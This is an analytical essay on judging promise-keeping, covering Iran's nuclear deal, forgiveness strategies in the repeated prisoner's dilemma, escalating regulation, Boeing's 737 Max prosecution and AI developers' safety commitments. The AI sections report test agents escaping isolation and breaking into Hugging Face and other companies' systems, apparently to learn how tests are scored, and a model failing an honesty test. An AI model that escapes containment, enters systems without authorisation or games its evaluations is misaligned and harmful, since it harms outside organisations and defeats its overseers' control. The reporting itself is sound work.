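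Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and reduced inspectors' access in early 2021. That April it started enriching uranium to 60 percent. The agreed limit was 3.67 percent, and weapons use roughly 90 percent. Inspectors reported the excess, but the threat of American sanctions could no longer deter Iran because the sanctions were already in force. In talks on reviving the agreement, Iran asked for a guarantee that the United States would not leave again, but the Biden administration replied that it could not bind a future president. Bargaining power, which Mattes emphasises, would not have solved this problem on its own.

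By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the IAEA. On 12 June the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its separate obligations to account for nuclear material. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet on 15 June, so the attacks gave Iran another reason to doubt American offers.

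In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, less than two months before the right to use it expired. Russia and China rejected the step as invalid but could not block it in the Security Council, and UN sanctions returned at the end of September. Snapback could not undo what Iran had learned about enrichment since 2019. At the end of 2025, inspectors still had no access to the bombed enrichment plants and could not verify where the uranium enriched to 60 percent was.

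## Responding to a further breach

Suppose the cooperative accepts the agreement with an inspector and plants rice. The inspector reports nothing wrong in May, but in August the river runs low again and the crop fails. If the cooperative counts this as a breach, the board has kept four of the eight promises it was tempted to break, and the estimate falls from 0.56 to (4 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.50. That equals the trust threshold with an inspector, so the figures no longer give the cooperative a reason to prefer either crop.

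Until now the cooperative has treated the board's conduct as something to predict, but how the cooperative responds to the low river will also affect what the board does in later summers. The board loses nothing by cheating again if the cooperative forgives it at once, but it has no reason to reform if the cooperative will never deal with it again.

### How long to refuse

Suppose the river runs low by accident one summer in ten even when the board keeps its word, and the cooperative can't tell an accident from a breach. The cooperative therefore refuses any agreement for a fixed number of years after every low summer. As before, the board earns 0.5 in a year when it keeps its word and 1 when it cheats, and the board values each year at 90 percent of the one before.

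| Refusal after a low summer | Worth to the board of always keeping its word | Worth of cheating once, then keeping its word | Share of years with an agreement if the board is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 5.50 | 100% |
| One year | 4.59 | 4.72 | 91% |
| Two years | 4.27 | 4.11 | 83% |
| Five years | 3.65 | 2.94 | 67% |
| For ever | 2.63 | 1.00 | The agreement lasts ten summers on average |

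The figures for a two-year refusal depend on V, the value of the agreement to a board that always keeps its word. That board earns 0.5 now. The agreement then continues next year with probability 0.9 or resumes in three years with probability 0.1, so V = 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9V + 0.1 × 0.9³V, or 4.27. Cheating earns 1 now and makes the refusal certain, so it is worth 1 + 0.9³V, or 4.11.

Two years is the shortest refusal that leaves the board better off honest than cheating. Longer refusals also deter cheating, but both valleys lose more good summers after accidents. In Phelan's model the farmers could refuse for eight years without this drawback, because an honest government never appeared to break its word. The right length also depends on how much the board gains by cheating. If it gained 2 instead of 1, the cooperative would need to refuse for eight years.

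### When both sides retaliate

The cooperative can hurt the board too, by withholding its spring payment, and the board may then respond by withholding water. Game theorists study such exchanges with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0.

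A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. This strategy won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in the late 1970s. But it works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, and the two then take turns defecting.

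| Round | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates |
| 3 | Cooperates, copying B | Defects, copying A |
| 4 | Defects, copying B | Cooperates, copying A |
| 5 | Cooperates, copying B | Defects, copying A |

The players keep taking turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation, or it may leave both defecting. If mistakes are rare and the game is long, the players both cooperate in a quarter of the rounds, alternate in half and both defect in a quarter, averaging 2.25 points. Discover's *Forgiveness Math* points out that players who chose at random would do just as well.

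The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied a remedy called *generous tit-for-tat*, which always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives each defection with probability q. A player who defects once against this strategy and then goes back to cooperating gains 5 − 3 = 2 points, but loses 3 points in the next round if the partner retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − q. The player therefore expects no net gain from defecting if 3(1 − q) is at least 2, so q can be at most one third. A player who always defected would average 1 + 4q points, which exceeds the 3 points from mutual cooperation only if q is above one half, so one third is the stricter limit.

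At that rate, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before both players cooperate again. The rate depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector earned 4 points instead of 5, the players could safely forgive two defections in three.

Being unpredictable also helps. Axelrod found that *tit for two tats*, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won his first tournament. Someone entered it in the second, and it finished 24th of 63 because other programs exploited it by defecting every other round. The cooperative would have the same problem if it announced that it always overlooks a breach in a single dry summer.

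Forgiving strategies also depend on stricter ones to succeed. When Nowak and Sigmund simulated evolution among 100 randomly chosen strategies, constant defectors took over. When they added a small share of tit-for-tat players at the start, those players drove out the defectors, and generous tit-for-tat then replaced tit-for-tat. Nowak (2008) adds in *Generosity* that this success doesn't last, because unconditional cooperators can spread among generous players, and they eventually allow defectors to return.

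The party that made the mistake can also end the quarrel. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares generosity with contrition. A contrite player who defects by accident accepts the other's retaliation and keeps cooperating, so both players are cooperating again after one round of punishment. The paper found that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to mistakes, and that contrition works even better against players who have.

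If the gate jams, a contrite board would accept losing the next spring payment and release the water anyway. Contrition can't help if the board doesn't know it has let the cooperative down. If farmers further downstream drain the river, for example, the board will think it kept its word and the cooperative is cheating.

An apology could serve the same purpose if the party making it has to give something up. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* simulates broken agreements and finds that forgiving survives as a strategy when apologies are sincere, which in the model means that the apologizer gives up enough that a habitual cheat would not keep apologizing.

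### How people play when actions can go wrong

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) tested how people behave in this situation. At Harvard, 384 participants played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas with anonymous partners. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. After each round, there was a 7 in 8 chance of another with the same partner. In most sessions, the computer had a 1 in 8 chance of reversing each choice. Players knew when it had reversed their own choice but not when it had reversed their partner's, so they couldn't be sure whether a partner had meant to defect.

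When cooperation gave the partner only 3 points, players could not, in theory, sustain any cooperative pattern of play, and they cooperated 32 percent of the time. At the higher benefits, the rate was 49 to 61 percent. Fudenberg and colleagues also varied the error rate in the sessions with a benefit of 8 points.

| | No errors | Errors in 1 choice in 16 | Errors in 1 choice in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
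| Cooperated straight after a partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Went back to cooperating after retaliating | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Cooperated overall | 78% | 82% | 59% |

Players gave a partner the benefit of the doubt much more often when a defection could be an accident, and many later gave that possibility as their reason. Fudenberg and colleagues were surprised that players were no more patient at the higher error rate than at the lower one.

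Fudenberg and colleagues tested whether patience helped players. They estimated which strategies people had used, then simulated how well each would do against that mix of strategies when 1 in 8 choices was an error.

| Strategy | Average points per game, benefit of 3 | Average points per game, benefit of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 21.04 |
| Never cooperate again after any defection | 3.02 | 23.99 |
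| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 29.01 |
| Tit for two tats | 1.53 | 29.67 |
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 28.13 |

When cooperation offered large gains, the patient strategy earned more than any other that people used, and never forgiving did badly. The ranking nearly reversed when the gains were small. Even at a benefit of 8 points, about 23 percent of players seem to have always defected. Some of them hardly ever tried cooperating, so they had little chance to discover that it earned more.

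*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, records that Camerer and colleagues successfully repeated the study in 2016. The advantage of patience is fragile, though, because a player who defected in the first round and then played tit for two tats would have earned 29.73 points, slightly more than the best strategy in use. Nobody seems to have tried this in those sessions, but a counterpart with years to study an assessor might.

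The stakes also differ from those on the river. In the sessions with the highest benefit, a player who trusted a defector lost 2 points, while mutual cooperation earned each player 6. The cooperative, by contrast, risks 4 units to gain 1. Patience is therefore much riskier with all the land at stake, although the cooperative could give the board a second chance on a tenth of it.

### Regulators that escalate

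A regulator usually can't walk away from a company that breaks the rules, but it can change how it deals with the company. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with persuasion, escalate only if it fails, and ease off when the company starts to comply. They arranged the responses in a pyramid, with advice and persuasion at the base, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the tip, permanent revocation.

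Their reasoning resembles that behind tit-for-tat. A regulator that starts with punishment angers companies that were trying to comply, while one that only persuades is easy for cheats to ignore. The severe penalties at the top are meant to make persuasion work at the bottom. In later work Braithwaite matched the levels to different causes of failure, with deterrence for companies that calculate whether to comply and loss of the licence for those that are incompetent or irrational.

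In *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), the legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black objected that escalating sanctions one step at a time is unsuitable where a single failure could be catastrophic. The threat of the harshest sanction also has to be believable, and a regulator can hardly threaten to close a town's only water supplier.

Winston Harrington's *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) shows how a regulator can get some compliance even with weak penalties. Harrington, an economist, wanted to explain why American firms seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time even though inspectors came rarely and seldom fined anyone. In his model, the regulator divides firms into two groups and inspects one more often than the other. It moves violators into the more heavily inspected group and lets them leave it by complying.

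Suppose compliance costs a firm 1 a year and the law caps the fine at 1.5. Each year, inspectors visit 10 percent of the firms in the ordinary group and 30 percent of the firms in the target group. An ordinary firm that fails an inspection pays nothing but moves to the target group. A target firm that fails pays the fine and stays in that group, while one that passes returns to the ordinary group.

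A target firm that violates the rules pays an average fine of 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 a year, less than half the cost of complying. It will still comply, because passing an inspection is its only way back to a group where violations are nearly free. If it values each year at 90 percent of the one before, its total future costs are 4.13 if it complies whenever it is in the target group and 4.50 if it never complies. Firms that comply only when they are in the target group spend a quarter of their time there, so they comply a quarter of the time. If inspectors spread the same number of visits evenly over all firms, the average fine would be about 0.23 and no firm would ever comply.

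The regulator has to let firms leave the target group, but not too easily. If only one passed inspection in three led to release, firms would spend half their time under close watch, but they would comply during that time only if the fine were at least 2.26. If no firm could ever leave, the fine would have to be 3.33.

In this example, a firm that earns its release from close inspection starts violating again at once, like the opportunist in Phelan's model once it has rebuilt its reputation. Good conduct under close inspection therefore shows that the inspections work, but it is weak evidence of what the firm will do without them.

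### How American agencies weigh a company's past

Under the Justice Department's manual, US federal prosecutors should consider a company's earlier misconduct when deciding whether to charge it. The department set out in 2022 how they should weigh that record. They generally give less weight to criminal cases settled more than ten years before the new misconduct began, and to civil or regulatory cases settled more than five years before. They give more weight to past misconduct that had the same root cause or involved the same managers. They can also discount what a subsidiary did before the company bought it, if the company has since dealt with the problem. They compare a company in a heavily regulated industry with others in that industry.

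These allowances fit much of the research on alliances and criminal records, except that their time limits are abrupt. When the cooperative assessed the river board's promises, it reduced the weight of an entry by a tenth for each year of age, leaving 59 percent after five years and 35 percent after ten. Prosecutors can still count an old case if it is part of a pattern. Under the department's separate policy for companies that report their own crimes, revised in 2025, a company with a recent or similar criminal case can lose the presumption that prosecutors will not charge it.

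Under US procurement rules, an agency may bar a contractor from new contracts only to protect the government, not to punish the contractor. Even if the contractor has committed fraud, the official in charge must consider its *present responsibility*, meaning whether the government can safely do business with it now. The contractor has to prove that the government can. It can show that it reported the misconduct, disciplined those responsible, compensated the government and introduced new controls, and that its managers understand how serious the misconduct was. A bar should generally last no more than three years, and the official can shorten it after a genuine change of ownership or management.

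The chance to regain its right to bid gives a contractor a reason to reform. But most of the evidence it can offer is paperwork and new procedures, and the study of people contesting background checks found that similar evidence of rehabilitation did not predict less reoffending. Agencies also depend on some contractors. In 2003 the US Air Force suspended three Boeing units from new contracts after Boeing employees obtained a rival's confidential documents, and it lifted the suspension 20 months later.

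### Boeing and the 737 Max

Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration by misleading it about a flight-control system linked to the crashes. At the same time, the department signed a deferred prosecution agreement, promising to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. Boeing admitted the facts, agreed to pay about $2.5 billion and promised to strengthen its fraud prevention programme.

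The department held against Boeing that it had hindered the first six months of the investigation and had settled a case with the FAA over safety and quality in 2015. Prosecutors credited the company's later cooperation and internal reforms. They also found that two technical pilots had carried out the deception and that senior managers had not facilitated it, and they decided that Boeing didn't need an independent monitor.

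On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew off a 737 Max in flight. That May, the department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an effective anti-fraud programme. Boeing disagreed, but the agreement left the judgement to the department. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for victims' families, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the blowout exposed Boeing's failure to meet its obligations. But a badly fitted panel appears to be a failure of competence, and the agreement was about fraud, so the accident alone could not establish a breach.

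Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December, objecting to a diversity requirement in the choice of monitor and to the court's small role in overseeing the company. After the change of administration, the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and made a new agreement with Boeing in May 2025.

| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea deal, rejected | 2025 agreement |
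|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | None if Boeing complied | Yes | None |
| Fine | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
| Money for families | $500 million | For the judge to decide | $444.5 million |
| Required spending on compliance and safety | No set amount | $455 million | $455 million |
| Oversight | Boeing reports on itself | Independent monitor | Consultant hired by Boeing |

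The department argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, which would then escape further punishment. The risk was real, since a jury had acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022, although prosecutors also had Boeing's own admission of the facts. The department also credited Boeing with improving its anti-fraud programme. At a hearing described in Yamat's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*, the company's lawyer said more than 60 families supported the deal and dozens more did not oppose it.

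Thirty-one families asked the appeals court to revive the case, objecting that prosecutors had not properly consulted them. One father who lost his wife and three children said only a trial would bring real accountability. The families had some grounds for distrust, because O'Connor had ruled in 2022 that the department broke victims' rights law by failing to confer with them before the 2021 agreement.

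O'Connor nevertheless dismissed the charge in November 2025. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). He noted that the department had wanted a monitor because Boeing had failed to reform itself, and now relied on a consultant chosen by Boeing. But he held he could not block a dismissal merely because he disagreed with the government about the public interest. He found that prosecutors had not acted in bad faith and had this time met their duties to the families.

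In March 2026, three appeals court judges unanimously upheld the dismissal of the criminal case against Boeing (WTOP News, 2026, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*). Cassell complains that the same court called the families' challenge premature in 2023 and too late in 2026. In May, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

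The breach cost Boeing about $1.1 billion under the 2025 agreement, but two fifths of that was for its own compliance, safety and quality programs. Boeing also avoided the conviction it had risked by breaching the 2021 agreement. A company deciding whether to comply with a similar agreement could reasonably conclude that the Justice Department would rather negotiate again than go to trial.

The FAA's response was closer to Harrington's model. In 2019 it had taken over the final safety certification of each new 737 Max, a task it had previously delegated to Boeing. After the panel blew off, it also limited production to 38 a month. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue certificates again for some aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. The next month it raised the production limit to 42. While easing these controls, it also proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations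 that included interfering with the independence of safety officials.

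## The record of AI developers' safety commitments

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, have made many public promises about safety. When the companies made these promises, few carried any penalty for breaking them. A government, customer or citizen deciding whether to rely on a new promise can sort the companies' record the way the cooperative sorted the board's.

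### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in 2024. xAI has not signed. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, to publish what their models can and can't do, and to protect their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

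Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team then settled disagreements. On average, the companies met 53 percent of the indicators.

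At least 14 of the 16 companies met each of seven indicators, so those indicators do little to distinguish the companies. Four of the seven are about labeling AI-generated sound and images, and companies without models that generate these received full marks. Another is reporting what a model can do, which any company does to sell it. The last column of the table leaves out all seven.

| Company | All 30 indicators | The 23 less widely met |
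|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 78% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 74% |
| Google | 77% | 70% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 65% |
| Amazon | 67% | 57% |
| Meta | 67% | 57% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% | 41% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13% | 9% |

The order stays the same, but the average falls by 12 points. Downs and colleagues made the same objection to counting how often states comply with undemanding treaties.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their abstract and 23 percent in their results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which they list at zero in one place and full marks in another. The next-lowest average was 34 percent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

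Small gaps between companies' scores mean little, because the two researchers at first disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, or about seven per company. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, finished only one indicator apart.

### When silence counts as failure

A zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. The companies had not promised to publish such evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. A company that did the promised work but published no evidence of it therefore scores the same as one that did nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a company may have good reasons not to describe its security measures.

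A company's silence is stronger evidence that it broke a promise if companies that keep such promises usually say so. Suppose an assessor starts at even odds that a company has kept a promise. A company that rewards outsiders for finding flaws wants them to know about the rewards, so perhaps 80 percent of such companies would announce them. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, and the probability that the company kept the promise falls to 0.17. If only 30 percent of companies with good security would describe it, silence has a ratio of 0.7, and the probability falls only to 0.41. The study's lowest scores are therefore for security, the area where a zero is the weakest evidence of a broken promise. Some of that silence was avoidable, though, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to meet two of the three security indicators.

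A positive score can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. He complained that OpenAI's reward programme excluded flaws in its models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for its rewards. The programme may have changed in between, or the commitment's wording may be too loose to settle the matter. OpenAI also scored a point for internal testing,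 although a whistleblower had told the Washington Post that the company planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe.

None of these scores shows what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories report within six months what they did about each promise, partly so outsiders can see whether anything changed.

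### Grading safety instead of promises

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on a broader set of questions. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and company survey answers collected up to 3 June. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

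Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both Cs, and Meta scored 1.32, a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, while xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

For these grades, the reviewers judged companies against absolute standards of safety, whether or not the companies had promised to meet them. A company that promises nothing can still fail, so the grades don't measure how reliably a company keeps its word. Some indicators measure cooperation with the institute or agreement with its concerns, such as whether a company answered the institute's own survey or endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The four companies that did not answer the survey received the four lowest scores. They may have had little to report, or their silence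 may have counted against them.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral objected that the approach penalises companies that publish their model weights so that customers can add their own safety controls. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company stops customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety framework, a document setting out which risks a company will test for and what it will do about them.

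The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far the experts disagreed. Its most useful finding for judging reliability is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their systems approached specified dangers.

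### Pledges withdrawn in the open

The best documented of these changes is Anthropic's. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to introduce stricter safeguards or pause if a model became capable enough to, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would no longer stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

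Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies ended only after more powerful models had appeared. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

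Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic gave another reason, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He said the old policy put the company under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. The pressure still matters to an assessor, because a developer that both sets a threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it can avoid a burdensome promise without openly breaking it.

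Anthropic revised the policy openly, announcing the change and publishing the new text. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that the policy had always allowed for revision. Anthropic had specifically warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks the company for its openness but argues that it still broke promises that people had relied on.

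On the river, the cooperative could overlook the board's withdrawal in March because nobody had planted yet. Similarly, a legislator who was still deciding in February 2026 whether AI needed stricter laws could take the new policy into account. But an engineer who had joined Anthropic years earlier because of the old policy could not undo that decision, and was in the position of a farmer who had already planted when the board withdrew.

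The timing also fits the commitment problem, because in 2023 the dangerous capabilities were still remote and a promise to pause over them required little immediate sacrifice. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was increasingly hard to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (2026) records a smaller case from May 2025, when the company introduced its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards but also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Not every revision loosened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

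Laws that require developers to follow their own frameworks may not prevent this kind of change. Just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the scaling policy because it lists risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. The law therefore bound Anthropic only to the vague promises in this framework, not to the detailed ones in its scaling policy.

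Other developers made similar changes with less explanation. The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, and that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments. LeVeck and Narang's argument about hard times applies here, because when nearly every leading developer withdraws a promise, the withdrawal is weak evidence about any one of them but stronger evidence about that kind of promise. An assessor should expect any developer to give up a pledge to pause unilaterally once competition makes pausing a serious disadvantage.

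### Alleged breaches and missing documents

The sharpest accusation against OpenAI concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI launched with a classification of "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, for a model with this classification. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

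OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant those safeguards to apply only when a model could also act on its own for long periods, a capability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Gallagher gives this account, including OpenAI's reply, on behalf of the Midas Project, which made the accusation.

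The cooperative left disputed wording out of its count, but that rule is too generous here because OpenAI wrote the clause, interpreted it and benefited from the interpretation. If an assessor thinks that 40 percent of developers that would keep a new pledge would have read the clause as OpenAI did, compared with 70 percent of those that would break one, the likelihood ratio is 0.57. The episode then counts against OpenAI, but less than a clear breach would. No independent body could settle the clause's meaning before the release, and SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is small compared with what a leading developer can gain from a new model.

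xAI's case leaves less room for argument. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised to publish and follow safety frameworks. By its own deadline, in February 2025, xAI had produced only a draft consisting largely of placeholders. It published a fuller version six months late. This version stated that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that losing control is arguably a greater danger with models that carry out tasks on their own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just inside the limit at 49 percent.

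xAI missed the deadline for its framework. The release appears to have breached the framework, unless coding models were exempt. Either way, xAI set itself a clear numerical limit and, within days, declined to apply it at the first reported test.

Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, also signed in Seoul, but neither had published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. This failure counts heavily against them because writing a framework takes little effort compared with delaying a model, and several competitors had done it. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no framework either, but they had not signed in Seoul and so did not break that promise.

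Google's safety framework commits it to running new evaluations whenever an update brings meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance. On 12 February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. In reply to a follow-up question, the spokesperson said Google had done further safety checks. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

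If she is right, users had a new frontier model for seven days before Google published its evaluation. Google may still have run the evaluation on time and only published it late. In that case, the first answer would be the more serious problem, because it would have misled people who were trying to check.

Gallagher describes no comparable case at Meta. The institute's reviewers criticised the content of Meta's framework rather than its timing, saying it did not disclose thresholds and gave the board no stated power over releases. In 2024 Stein-Perlman said that Meta did not appear to test whether its models could copy themselves, a test the White House commitments required. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a step towards self-replication. That is at most a partial answer, because the commitment named self-replication separately.

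### Systems that broke out of tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the test would be scored.

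The failed isolation was a failure of competence. To also call it a broken promise, an assessor would have to find a containment commitment that OpenAI didn't meet. The White House commitments covered testing models for hacking ability and protecting their weights, but not keeping agents under test away from other companies' systems. OpenAI's own framework is more likely to contain such a commitment. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex looks more serious after July because it concerned safeguards against unintended behaviour, though applying them in February might not have prevented the break-in.

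Anthropic disclosed intrusions of its own on 30 July. According to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, Claude models reached the internet in three incidents and entered real companies' systems without authorisation. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the incidents happened during misconfigured evaluations going back to April.

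Developers control how they set up their tests, so Anthropic can't excuse these incidents as events outside its control. Several failures over a few months are also harder to excuse than one. They should lower an assessor's confidence in any pledge that depends on containing models, whatever the company intends. They are weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would keep a pledge to publish a report.

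Companies also choose how to describe such failures. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, points to a letter Anthropic sent to Congress about the intrusions. In it, Anthropic described them as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence that the models had harmful goals. The company later backed away from this description. The difference matters because a company can fix a faulty setting quickly, but a model that looks for ways out of its tests will exploit the next faulty setting too. The job-applicant experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest why a company might choose the milder description before it knows the cause.

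Alibaba Cloud fared better in a similar case. After one of its AI agents acted without permission, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the company credit for dealing with the problem properly.

### Who reports what, and when

The time a company takes to report a failure is part of its record. Hugging Face was attacked between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. By that account, OpenAI can't have hidden its role before the 20th, but it discovered that role four days after the victim's disclosure, which points to poor monitoring. Anthropic's earliest intrusion took place in April and went unreported until the end of July. To judge Anthropic's candour, an assessor also needs to know when the company discovered that intrusion.

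A developer that reports its broken commitments can look less reliable than one that hides them. Suppose two developers each make 20 commitments. The first breaks four and reports all four, while the second breaks eight, of which outsiders discover two. An assessor who counts only known breaches would prefer the second developer, even though it broke twice as many commitments.

Anthropic added to its own record of lapses when it reviewed its first year under its scaling policy. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, left some basic techniques out of its tests, and not designed one set of tests to provide the safety margin that the policy described. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Readers can reasonably credit it for disclosing problems that few outsiders could have noticed, but it then responded to the missed deadline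 partly by lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

OpenAI deserves similar credit for two admissions. It wrote in its report on GPT-5.3-Codex that its safeguards might appear to fall short, which gave its critics their best evidence. It was also the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how outside testing related to its internal use of new models, and it disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use.

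### Commitments kept

Anthropic has the longest public list of kept commitments, partly because it publishes its own list. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It also promised a broader risk report every three to six months under the revised policy. The first appeared with the policy, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August.

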